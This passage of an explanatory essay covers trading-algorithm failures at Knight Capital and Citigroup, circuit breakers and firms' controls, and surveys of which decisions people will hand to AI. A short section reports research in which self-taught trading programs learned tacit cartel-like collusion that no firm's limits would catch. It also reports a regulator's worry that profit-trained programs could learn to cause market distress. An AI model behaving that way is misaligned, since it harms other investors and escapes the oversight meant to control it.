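Trading volume was a bad guide to how many people wanted to buy. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments and avoid holding much, bought the first contracts and then passed them to each other. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Suppose 10,000 contracts normally change hands in a minute, so the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If traders pass the same contracts around and volume doubles, the algorithm sells 1,800, although no new buyers have appeared. Traders then pass the extra contracts around too.

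By 2:45 the buy orders waiting in this market had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system then automatically paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise. The algorithm kept selling until about 2:51, so switching it off didn't end the fall.

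Emergency stops contributed to a separate crisis in individual shares. Many firms' trading programs paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data was wrong. This was prudent for each firm, as it was for each Waymo car to wait at a dark traffic light. But the firms that paused were normally the ones ready to buy, and a significant number of them withdrew completely. Orders to sell at any price were then filled at "stub quotes", absurd prices that firms posted only because the rules required them always to quote something. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

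People still disagree about how much the mutual fund's sale mattered. The Chicago exchange objected that it made up only 1.3% of the day's volume in those contracts, but that volume includes the hours when the market was working normally. In the 13 minutes before the pause, longer-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought, and the algorithm alone sold about 35,000. Without the algorithm, these investors' sales would not have exceeded their purchases, if everyone else had behaved the same. But others might have behaved differently, and other investors were also selling heavily, so the algorithm was probably the main trigger in a market that was already fragile.

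Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, was also manipulating the market on the day of the 2010 flash crash. In 2015, US authorities charged him with placing large orders he intended to cancel, which made it look as though many people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty the following year. His share of the blame for the crash is hard to estimate, because he had used the same trick on many days when nothing dramatic happened.

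### Knight Capital

Unlike the mutual fund's algorithm, Knight Capital's did not do what its user had asked. Knight was one of the largest US brokers and accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installed new code on seven of the firm's eight order-sending servers but missed the eighth.

The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped that function once a customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and didn't retest the function. The new code reused the signal that had once switched the old function on. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server received 212 small customer orders and kept sending orders to the exchanges to fill them, because it had no way to detect that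 they were already complete.

Knight had several chances to catch this. A second technician could have checked the installation, but the firm had no rule requiring this. From about 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old function. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening at 9:30, senior staff saw on their risk monitor that an unusual holding was growing. The monitor didn't display the limits, raise an alarm or block any orders.

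The staff then tried to repair the program while it was still trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This switched on the old function there too, and made the problem worse. Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold $3.15 billion of others without meaning to, and it lost more than $460 million (it first estimated $440 million) getting rid of these positions. The loss averaged a little over $10 million a minute. At that rate, stopping the program after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million, saving roughly $409 million.

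Stopping early might well have saved more than the average rate of loss implies. Knight lost money partly by trading out of its unwanted shares, and unloading a large holding moves the price more than unloading a small one. If the cost per share rises in proportion to the size of the holding, a holding one-ninth as big costs one eighty-first as much to unload, so stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $6 million. That assumption is crude, and the program's later minutes were probably worse than its first ones.

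An automatic limit would have helped even more than a person who reacted quickly. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. The firm's positions grew to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a working limit would have stopped the program in about one second.

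Rule 15c3-5 was already in force, and Knight had reviewed its controls under it. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They didn't ask what would happen if the order-sending program itself went wrong. The previous October, a desk at Knight had accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, and the firm fixed that particular problem without looking for similar ones. Knight paid $12 million, under 3% of what the mistake had already cost, to settle what the SEC says was its first case under the rule.

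### Citigroup

Ten years later, Citigroup accidentally sold $1.4 billion of shares even though it had most of the safeguards that Knight lacked. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, explains how this happened.

On 2 May 2022 a trader in London wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for the value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

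The screen would usually have made this mistake obvious, but a data feed was down and the software filled in a price of −1 for each unit. Multiplying 58 million units by −1 gave −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see for a sale of $58 million. The correct total appeared in other fields, but the trader checked only this one.

A window then opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode most of them with one click. A second window showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

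| What happened to the basket | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Limits that traders can't override blocked part | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejected part | 7 | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspended part after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control stopped the rest | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Only $1.4 billion of shares were sold, about 0.3% of the basket, but that was 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. Citigroup's limits helped keep the figure down, as did the algorithm's design, which spread sales over the whole day. If the algorithm had sold everything at once, the trader would have had no time to cancel.

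At 9:07, eleven minutes after placing the order, the trader saw on a risk screen that something was wrong, and cancelled it at 9:10:30 after several attempts. A kill switch that takes several attempts is much less useful, because the selling continues in the meantime. Citigroup was selling about $100 million of shares a minute on average, so at that rate it sold roughly $350 million between the trader noticing the problem and stopping the order.

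Staff monitoring for such errors reacted more slowly than the trader. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and a desk that usually handled outside clients was covering for them. That desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders and didn't escalate them. As prices fell, its staff phoned other desks and read the news to find out why. Another team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

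In 2022, an index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the start of a sale by Citigroup. The flash crash prompted ESMA, the EU markets regulator, to review firms' controls. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it a further £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

Two simple limits would have reduced the damage. Since 2013, Citigroup had prevented its New York desk from sending a basket above a fixed total ($4 billion in 2022), but the London desk had no such limit. The FCA found that such a limit in London would have blocked the whole order. The bank also had a control that suspended sales of a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed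 it for the next two years. Within two weeks of the accident, Citigroup had introduced the first limit in London and restored the second to 5%.

The 711 warnings did almost nothing, partly because people who see long lists of warnings on ordinary days learn to dismiss them unread. A hard limit blocks an order whether or not anyone is paying attention. Firms can't make every limit hard, because some unusual orders are genuine, but an order for $444 billion was clearly a mistake.

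### What cancelling a trade can't undo

After the 2010 crash, the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel every trade at a price 60% or more away from its level at 2:40 p.m. This removed over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities, but any cutoff would have left some victims without a remedy. If a share was priced at $40 at 2:40 p.m., someone who sold it for $15.60 (61% below) got it back, while someone who sold it for $16.40 (59% below) lost $23.60 and was not compensated.

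According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, investors who sold at depressed prices during the flash crash could have lost heavily, even though more than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes were sold within 10% of their earlier price. About 2 billion shares traded, so the remaining 2% could be as many as 40 million.

Cancelling a trade also moves the loss to somebody else. Suppose Ann's automatic order sells a $40 share to Ben for $10, and Ben resells it to Carol for $30. The exchange cancels the first trade but not the second, because $30 is only 25% below the share's $40 value. Ann gets her share back and Ben gets his $10. But Ben still owes Carol a share, so he has to buy one for $40, which is $10 more than she paid him. He bears this loss because he bought from Ann when nobody else would.

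Firms deciding whether to keep trading during the 2010 flash crash later told investigators that they had considered the risk that exchanges would cancel one side of their trades. That risk gave buyers another reason to stay away when they were most needed. Fixed, published thresholds for cancelling trades reduce this problem because buyers can work out which trades will stand. Exchanges adopted clearer thresholds after the crash and kept to them when Knight's program misfired. They cancelled trades in only six of the affected stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%, and Knight had to bear the losses on the remaining trades.

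Outside stock markets, customers may have no such protection. In November 2026 the price of bitcoin in Canadian dollars fell to C$24,250 on the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken, about 70% below the price elsewhere. Smith (2026), in *Kraken to Honor BTC/CAD Trades After 70% Price Dislocation*, reports that Kraken let the trades stand. Anyone who sold one bitcoin at the bottom lost more than C$50,000 to the buyer. Stock exchanges would have cancelled that trade under their 60% threshold.

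Some errors have no obvious correction. On 29 October 2026, IG Securities in Japan filled some customers' orders at unintended prices and delayed others by about two hours, according to LeapRate's *IG Securities Japan Order Fill Problem* (2026). A broker can refund the difference on a wrong price, but nobody knows what a customer would have done next if a delayed order had gone through on time.

Selling what a program bought by mistake doesn't fully undo the error, because any loss on the sale is final. Knight Capital was able to sell every share it had bought by mistake, but it still lost $460 million.

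### Whether pauses calm a market

The five-second pause in 2010 is the best evidence that stopping a market can help. It did almost no harm, and prices recovered straight after it. Selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared during the pause, as expected if people had stayed away only because prices were moving too fast to trust. But this was a single event, and prices might have recovered anyway.

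The main objection to pauses is that they can cause the fall they are meant to stop. An investor who has to sell today and sees the market approaching a limit that would close it has good reason to sell immediately. If enough investors do this, their sales push the price to the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect.

A circuit breaker seems to have sped up a fall in Chinese share prices in January 2016. The breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes when a leading index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day at 7%. The index hit both limits on the breaker's first day. Three days later it hit both again within half an hour of the opening, taking only a minute or two to fall from the first to the second once trading resumed. The authorities suspended the breaker after four days. Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, so the breaker doesn't explain the whole decline, but the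 speed of that last drop is hard to explain without it.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues, presents a mathematical model of how circuit breakers affect trading before a halt. In the model, investors who have borrowed to buy shares fear being unable to sell during a halt, so they cut their holdings as prices approach the limit. Prices then swing more near the limit and are more likely to reach it than they would be without a breaker.

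The American experience is more encouraging. The S&P 500 fell by 7% and triggered a halt on four days in March 2020. On three of those days it closed below the level that triggered the halt, so the pauses didn't end the selling. But the index never reached the next limit at 13%, even on 16 March, when it closed 12% down. A strong magnet effect should have pushed it to the limit that day. A working group of the exchanges concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, although the exchanges were judging their own system.

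The difference between the two countries may be due to the gap between their first and second limits. The American gap is six percentage points, while China's was only two, so investors in China who had just sat through one halt could anticipate the next.

In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath compared Nasdaq-listed shares and found that pauses in single shares helped prices reach their new level, but the shares were more volatile and more expensive to trade afterwards. That fits the 2010 evidence reasonably well. A short pause helps when buyers are missing or the data may be wrong. When investors are selling because of bad news, a pause gives them time to think, but they may still want to sell.

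### How well firms control their algorithms now

Regulators see considerable improvement since Knight. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade limits on orders, and many ran these on internal servers, so an order in breach could not leave the firm. Firms also released new algorithms slowly, starting with small live trades that staff examined closely. Knight's installation would have struggled to pass this process. Some firms repeated the full procedure before using an algorithm in a new market, even if it had worked for years elsewhere.

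Most of the weaknesses involved staff and documentation. Some firms hadn't recorded who was responsible for a control, and some had outdated policies. Compliance staff are supposed to challenge the traders, but at some firms they knew too little about the algorithms to do so. Some firms tested their algorithms on too narrow a range of market conditions. Firms that bought algorithms from a supplier relied on the supplier's simulations, and some didn't understand well how the supplier had built them.

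These complaints matter even though the ten sets of limits work. Citigroup had limits too, and its trouble came from one that nobody had copied to London and another that nobody had reviewed. Controls tend to get out of date in this way when nobody is responsible for them.

The review covered a small sample of ten firms, and the FCA relied mainly on the firms' self-assessments, supporting documents and meetings. The review doesn't report any tests of the firms' kill switches. In *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, the FCA disclosed that it had required formal assurances of progress from two of the ten firms and had sent no further data requests by September 2025.

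Limits on orders also don't protect against a trading model that someone has altered without permission, because the model can still send orders of normal size. In January 2025 the investment company Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million to settle SEC charges over an employee who had made such changes to its models. The SEC found that staff had recognized the weakness that allowed this by March 2019, but the company didn't fix it until August 2023. Some client funds did worse as a result, and Two Sigma repaid $165 million. To prevent this, the company needed to control who could change the models' settings.

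The CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion piece for investment professionals, treats Two Sigma as an example of "governance drift", in which automated systems gain freedom while oversight stays the same. In one form of drift, staff widen a limit to avoid constant interruptions and never tighten it again. Citigroup's 15% setting is a better example of that than Two Sigma. The piece describes the weaknesses found in the FCA's ten-firm review as persistent "across the industry", which goes further than the FCA did, since most of the ten firms understood their duties well.

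People who monitor markets for abuse also depend on software. In September 2026, *Month-long power glitch hits key Apac trade surveillance tool* (Clancy, 2026) described a power fault that had disrupted a Nasdaq surveillance system in the Asia-Pacific region for a month. Nasdaq restored the alerts, but users said the tools for testing and adjusting them still weren't working properly. When many organizations rent the same surveillance system, one fault can disrupt monitoring at all of them at once.

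### Trading programs that learn

Knight's program followed instructions that people had written and then forgotten. Newer programs work out their own methods from data. In mid-2025 the investment firm Man Group confirmed that it was using an AI system to generate trading ideas, write the code for them and test them on past data. Giving such a system authority to trade is a bigger step. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*, reports that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of an AI agent going rogue. They have an obvious interest in believing this, but the risk is real.

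Programs trained on past data can also fail when a market changes its procedures. In October 2026 the head of India's National Stock Exchange, Ashishkumar Chauhan, blamed algorithms for turmoil in the auction that ends the trading day. He told traders to retrain their algorithms instead of asking the regulator to change the auction (Lai, 2026, *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil*). An exchange has reasons to prefer that explanation. If many firms' programs had trouble with the same auction, its design should be examined too.

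Central banks worry more about what could happen when all the programs work as intended. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that firms using similar models or data could take similar positions and sell at the same time in a crisis. This is a version of the common fault described earlier, except that no firm has made an error.

Trading programs with similar models can strain a market because they may all sell at once. On the morning of the flash crash, nearly $6 billion of buy orders were waiting in the S&P 500 futures market. As a rough illustration, suppose that 50 firms each have a program that may sell $100 million of these contracts after bad news. If their models differ and only five sell, the market can absorb the $500 million fairly easily. If the models are alike and all 50 sell, the $5 billion of sales would use up most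 of the buy orders.

The committee also raised the possibility that a program trained by trial and error, with profit as its only measure of success, could learn that it earns more when markets are in distress, and then act in ways that make distress more likely without being told to. The committee hasn't reported a case of this.

There is some evidence that programs can learn harmful behaviour that nobody asked for, at least in simulation. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji put self-taught trading programs into an artificial market. Although the programs had no way of communicating, they learned to trade less aggressively against each other than competitors should, and made larger profits as a result, like members of a cartel. In some conditions, each program learned that the others would retaliate if it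 competed hard. In others, they all wrongly learned that aggressive trading was unprofitable and continued to avoid it.

A simulated market is much simpler than a real one, where new competitors can arrive and undercut a cartel. Still, the result raises difficulties for regulators, who usually prove collusion by finding an agreement or a message, and for the safeguards. In the example of the 50 firms, each $100 million order could pass every limit its own firm set, and no firm would see a reason to use its kill switch. Only the exchange's pause responds to what all the programs do together, and it starts only after prices have moved.

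## Which decisions people are willing to hand over

Most people never chose to let programs trade shares or fly airliners, because firms and regulators made that choice for them. Surveys, however, ask people directly what they would hand over. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults in June 2025. In it, 74% said AI should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and 70% said the same about searching for fraud in benefit claims. But 73% wanted AI to play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and about two-thirds wanted it to play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love.

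Answers like these show what people would accept, which is different from what they should accept. Someone might refuse a program that would treat them better than an official would, and many Tesla drivers accepted Autopilot so readily that they stopped watching the road.

### Helping with a decision and making it

Pew asked whether AI should play "a role", which could mean anything from looking up a file to making the final decision. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* separates helping with a decision from making it. In a survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026, fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or faster access to a medical procedure. More people would let it help (34% with hiring and 26% with parole). Still, 45–54% opposed any use of AI in these decisions, so keeping a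 person in charge would win over some of those who object to AI deciding alone, but not most of them. Rutgers recruited people online instead of selecting them at random, which makes its percentages less reliable than Pew's.

Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Support for AI in Public Administration*, analysed answers from 987 people in the UK and 2,157 in Japan. On a scale from 1 (no support) to 5 (complete support), British support for AI in public administration averaged 2.72 for simple, routine tasks and 2.23 for complex ones. Japanese support averaged 3.08 and 2.75. Pickering and colleagues describe both publics as relatively open to AI in routine work, but this overstates British support, which was below the scale's midpoint of 3. The answers date from November 2024, and opinions may have changed since.

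Neither question is about setting policy. But Pickering and colleagues point out that a 2023 study by König, which asked similar questions, found that people felt much the same about AI in complex administrative tasks as about AI helping to make political decisions. If that still holds, governing belongs near the bottom of the list.

The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) covers what people expect from AI in government, not what they would allow it to do. On average across member countries, 43% were confident that AI would tailor services better to individual needs, but only 35% were confident that it would treat people fairly, and 37% that humans would keep the final say in critical areas. The survey listed six good outcomes, and 35% of people weren't confident of any of them. Up to a quarter were neutral or didn't know.

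### Activities that are part of who someone is

People may be reluctant to hand over some activities because those activities express who they are. Leung, Paolacci and Puntoni tested this with six studies of hobbies and household products in *Man Versus Machine* (2018). They argue that people who identify strongly with an activity want credit for the result and resist machines that take it away.

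In one experiment, 305 Americans imagined going fishing with a borrowed rod. Half of them also read that fishing was an important part of who they were, even though they weren't very good at it. In that group, 45% chose a rod that hooks the fish automatically, compared with 61% of the others. People generally thought the automatic rod would catch more fish, so doubts about its performance weren't why they turned it down.

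Leung and colleagues then tried to find out what caused the difference. Wanting credit for the catch explained part of it (estimate −0.30, 95% interval −0.60 to −0.10). They rule out expertise, enjoyment and the number of fish, but their evidence against enjoyment is weak. Its estimate was slightly larger (−0.32), and its interval only just included zero (−0.72 to 0.02). People also answered these questions after choosing a rod, so some may have been justifying their choice.

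Two other experiments offered a free battery pack that helps a cyclist pedal:

- Among 338 Dutch students, 66% of those who had just spent five minutes writing about cycling culture took the battery, compared with 78% of those who had written about flowers.
- Among 200 Americans who all imagined being keen cyclists, 57% took it for weekend rides and 80% for commuting. This is less convincing, because a battery is also more useful to someone hurrying to work.

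People who identify with an activity tend to resist machines that do all of it, but accept ones that leave them some of the work or control. Those who imagined being keen bakers were much less willing than others to borrow a machine that bakes the whole loaf (0.12 compared with 1.52, on a scale from −3 to 3). They were about as willing as others to borrow one that only kneads the dough, a less skilled task. Students who saw themselves as cooks disliked a cooking machine when the advertisement said it did everything at the touch of a button, but not when it stressed that the cook stayed in control.

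Most of this evidence comes from hypothetical choices. The exception is a survey of 150 car owners, in which the odds of owning a manual car rose by about a third with each extra point on a seven-point scale of how strongly people identified as drivers. This held after accounting for how well people could drive a manual and how reliable they thought automatics were. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a newer survey of 289 US adults, similarly found that people who worried automation would make an everyday task less fulfilling wanted less automation for it.

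### Moral and subjective decisions

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) studied decisions with more at stake than losing a fish, such as ones that can kill someone or keep them in prison. Each of the four experiments below had about 240 participants. Some were told that a human would decide and others that a machine would, and all rated how acceptable this was from 1 to 5. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average ratings, measured in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

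| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.26 |

These effects are large. The stakes were the same whether a person or a machine decided, so high stakes alone can't explain the gap, although they may make people care more about who decides. The surgery and drone stories called the machine "totally lacking in emotional compassion". That description probably widened the gap, but the gaps were even larger in the driving and parole experiments, which didn't include it.

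Bigman and Gray think people object to machines making these decisions because machines seem to lack a mind. Participants rated machines as less able to think than humans and far less able to feel. These ratings statistically accounted for some of the preference for human decisions about parole, and nearly all of it for surgery and drones. In later experiments, people found the machine's decision less acceptable than a human's even though it turned out well. Limiting the machine to giving advice reduced the objection. Describing it as more expert than a human also reduced the objection, but only when the description made this very obvious.

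Taste and feeling may matter as well as morals. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, argue that people expect algorithms to be worse at tasks that humans approach with intuition or emotion. Their evidence comes from four online experiments with more than 1,400 people and two field studies with more than 56,000. In one test, described in Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, they ran two Facebook advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm, and more people clicked on the one that claimed objective data was the best way to choose whom to date. Since both offered algorithmic advice, the difference came from how people thought about the task.

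Castelo and colleagues also found that people used algorithms more for subjective tasks when the algorithms seemed more human in their emotions. Bigman and Gray described a machine as more able to feel, but this didn't make people more willing to let it make moral decisions. Perhaps understanding feelings is enough for recommending a date, but people want whoever decides on parole to actually have them.

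### Capability and personal fit

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a review in *Psychological Bulletin*, combines 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI to a human only if they think AI is more capable and don't think the decision needs to fit them personally. MIT Sloan gives the example of predicting a product's sales, where people tend to prefer AI.

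The reviewers had coders rate each kind of decision on how capable AI seemed and whether personal fit seemed necessary. People preferred AI when it seemed capable and personal fit seemed unnecessary, with a fairly small effect size of 0.27. When either condition failed, they preferred humans, by 0.36 to 0.47 after the reviewers removed eight outliers. The studies varied so much that, even where both conditions held, a new study could plausibly find anything from a slight preference for humans (−0.14) to a fairly strong preference for AI (0.67).

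The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* also tests whether it matters how analytical or emotional a decision is. When the reviewers replaced either of their two conditions with one of these ratings, they could no longer predict when people would prefer AI. This counts against the idea that people reject algorithms simply because a task involves feelings. It is weaker evidence against Castelo and colleagues, because the ratings came from a panel of coders and Castelo and colleagues were interested in how the people making the choice saw the task.

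### Trust in government and the feeling of control

Most of these studies concern what a machine does for or to one person. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) examines how AI in public offices changes people's view of the government itself. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr treat the public as an employer who hands work to an agent and can't fully supervise it. They expected people to worry about becoming dependent on the system and being unable to challenge or understand its decisions. These worries are close to three of the tests for delegation: how hard it is to withdraw, whether its decisions can be contested, and whether they can be checked.

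The analysis covers 1,198 people in the UK. Each read three short descriptions of how their country might process tax returns, approve welfare benefits and assess the risk of releasing suspects on bail. For each task, they read one of five versions, chosen at random. In one version, human officials did the work. In the other four, AI did it with clear advantages, but three of those also included a problem. After each description, people answered questions about trust and control on seven-point scales.

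Describing the benefits of AI raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. But the comparison favored AI, because the tax story described human officials as slow and sometimes wrong, and the AI as fast, accurate and cheap. People may trust a government more when it pays refunds quickly, whoever processes them, and the experiment didn't include an efficient human tax office for comparison.

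The same imbalance makes the result on control more convincing, because the AI version described a better service and people who read it still agreed more strongly that the country was losing control over important decisions and that anonymous forces were making decisions about their lives.

| Version | Average sense of lost control (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | about 4.50 |
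| AI with benefits, but the state depends on it | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, but people can't easily challenge it | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, but nobody understands its decisions | 5.43 |

When officials did the work, 45.4% of people felt a loss of control (a score above the midpoint), compared with 81.6% when the description stressed dependence on AI. In all three versions of the description that included a problem, trust was lower than under human officials, and 66–71% of people wanted the state to use less AI.

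The increases in the last three rows are hard to interpret because those versions describe failures, not just risks. In the tax story about dependence, the government has laid off most of its auditors, the AI has made systematic errors with self-employed people's returns, and nobody left can find the cause. Most readers would feel less in control after that, whoever was to blame. A fair comparison would include a human equivalent, such as a private contractor that botched the same returns and that the state could no longer replace. Without one, the experiment can't show how much of the reaction was to AI.

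Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which governments adopt AI because it works well and the public turns against it later, as the problems become visible. This is plausible, but their survey, which took people a median of six and a half minutes, can't show how opinions change over years of using a real service.

The study also found some support for AI, with 45.4% of people wanting the state to use more of it after reading about human officials. That share fell to 23% after people read the description of AI with benefits, perhaps because many thought the AI described was enough. The paper also gives 45.4% for the sense of lost control, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

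### Whether identity explains the reluctance

People might resist handing government to a machine because governing expresses who they are as a community. They might also think the machine would govern badly, fear the results of a mistake, expect unfair treatment, or not be used to the idea.

Perceived competence has the most evidence behind it. It is one of the two conditions in the *Psychological Bulletin* review, and Pickering and colleagues found that believing in AI's benefits was the strongest predictor of support for it. In the UK, scoring two points higher on a seven-point measure of that belief was associated with 0.71 more support for AI in simple tasks, which is more than the gap between simple and complex tasks (0.49). Some of that is circular, because a person who says AI has many beneficial uses is already close to supporting it. In a cleaner test, *Understanding the Source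 of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), people rated answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them, and didn't systematically favour the human answers. People may care less about who did the work when they can judge it for themselves.

Competence can't fully explain which decisions people are willing to hand over. People turned down a fishing rod they expected to work better, objected to machines making moral decisions even when those decisions turned out well, and felt less in control of a government whose service had improved.

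The stakes of a decision don't explain Pew's results well. About two-thirds of Americans wanted AI to have no part in judging whether two people could fall in love, though a wrong guess does very little harm. Naming the wrong suspect in a crime can ruin a life, yet 61% would give AI at least a small role in identifying suspects. The comparison isn't perfect, because people may have assumed that a detective would check the AI's suspects, but if stakes were the main concern, more people should have accepted AI in judging love than in identifying suspects.

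OECD figures show that doubts about fairness are common, but people can object without them. In the tax story where nobody understands the AI, critics suspect it of favouring the rich. The story about dependence contains no such suspicion, yet the average sense of lost control across all three tasks was 5.43 for both versions.

If unfamiliarity were the main reason people resist AI, resistance should fade as they use it more, but the evidence is mixed. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a review of experiments with 76,142 consumers, finds a fairly small average aversion to AI (−0.21) and describes consumers' resistance as changing rapidly. The OECD reports that people who know more about AI are also more optimistic about its use in government, though optimists may be more likely to learn about it. But Rutgers found that the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50%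 to 72% between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, while overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at 46%. Estonians are used to dealing with their government online, yet more than 40% have low confidence in its use of AI.

Overall confidence held steady at 46%, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Both groups were judging the same technology, so its competence and novelty can't easily explain why they moved in opposite directions. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in the meantime, and people may trust AI more when their own side is in charge of it. Rutgers didn't test that explanation, but if it is right, people's confidence in AI depends partly on who controls it.

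Identity as a reason for resisting automation has good experimental support only for consumer products. Leung and colleagues varied how strongly people identified with an activity, or their reason for doing it, while keeping the product and its low stakes the same. Nobody seems to have done this for a decision about governing. Their explanation, that automation keeps people from taking credit for the result, also doesn't carry over easily, because few voters take credit for a tax code. The sense of control that Wuttke and colleagues measured seems closer to what citizens might lose, but someone can want control over a decision purely to prevent mistakes, not because it matters to their identity.

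There is also evidence that many people would welcome AI in government. One sign is the 45.4% who wanted more of it. Another is a 2024 study, cited by Pickering and colleagues, in which people trusted AI nearly as much as human experts to produce good results. Any explanation based on identity has to be consistent with this evidence, perhaps by applying only to some decisions or people.

A direct test would vary only what a decision expresses. For example, a town could let a program choose between two drainage pipes or between two designs for a war memorial. All the options would cost the same, experts would rate them equally good, and the town could replace either choice at the same cost. If residents objected more to the program choosing the memorial, even when they expected it to choose well, neither competence nor stakes could explain the difference.

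## Why decisions about how to govern are harder to delegate

Political decisions that set a society's rules and aims do badly on most of the six tests for delegation. Examples include adopting a constitution, deciding who can be a citizen, choosing what taxes are for, and going to war.

| Test | Constitution | Who is a citizen | Aims of taxation | Going to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Hard to amend, usually on purpose | The rule can change, but exile or lost years may be permanent | The next budget can change course | None for the dead |
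| Stakes | Very high | Very high for those left out | High | Extreme |
| Scope | Everyone, including later generations | Everyone who lives there or wants to | The whole economy | At least two countries |
| Checkability | Decades, if ever | Easy to spot a misapplied rule, hard to spot a bad one | Years, with many other causes at work | Nobody sees what peace would have brought |
| Time for review | Months or years | Months or years | Months | Minutes to months |
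| Exposure to manipulation | High: the authors may gain power | High: parties gain or lose voters | High: lobbying | High: enemies deceive each other |

Few decisions about how to govern are urgent, which counts in favor of delegating them. The aims of tax policy are also fairly easy to reverse, because a new parliament can repeal most of what the last one did. If reversibility mattered most, these aims would be reasonable to delegate, yet surveys suggest that few people would delegate any decision of this kind.

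The tests measure how likely an error is and how much damage it would do. They depend on two assumptions, that people can agree on what an error is and that whoever delegates the decision has the right to do so. Neither assumption is safe in politics, for five reasons.

### People disagree about the aim

Suppose a program can forecast the effects of two tax plans perfectly. Plan A raises the average household's income by $1,000 a year and does nothing for the poorest fifth. Plan B raises the average by $400 and the income of the poorest fifth by $1,500. Someone who cares most about total income will prefer A, while someone who cares most about poverty will prefer B. Even perfect forecasts can't settle which plan is better, because that depends on which outcome matters more.

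If people disagree about which outcomes are right, the argument for rule by the most knowledgeable fails at its first step. *The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) sets out the argument for such rule, which the philosopher David Estlund calls epistocracy and rejects. The first step is the claim that some outcomes are right whatever procedure produced them. The second is that some people know better than others how to reach those outcomes. The conclusion is that decisions would be more legitimate if those people made them. The same reasoning applies to a well-informed program.

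One reply is that the program could find out what people want and do that. This is harder than it sounds, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose three equally large groups rank three uses for a budget surplus:

- Group 1 prefers tax cuts, then hospitals, then defence.
- Group 2 prefers hospitals, then defence, then tax cuts.
- Group 3 prefers defence, then tax cuts, then hospitals.

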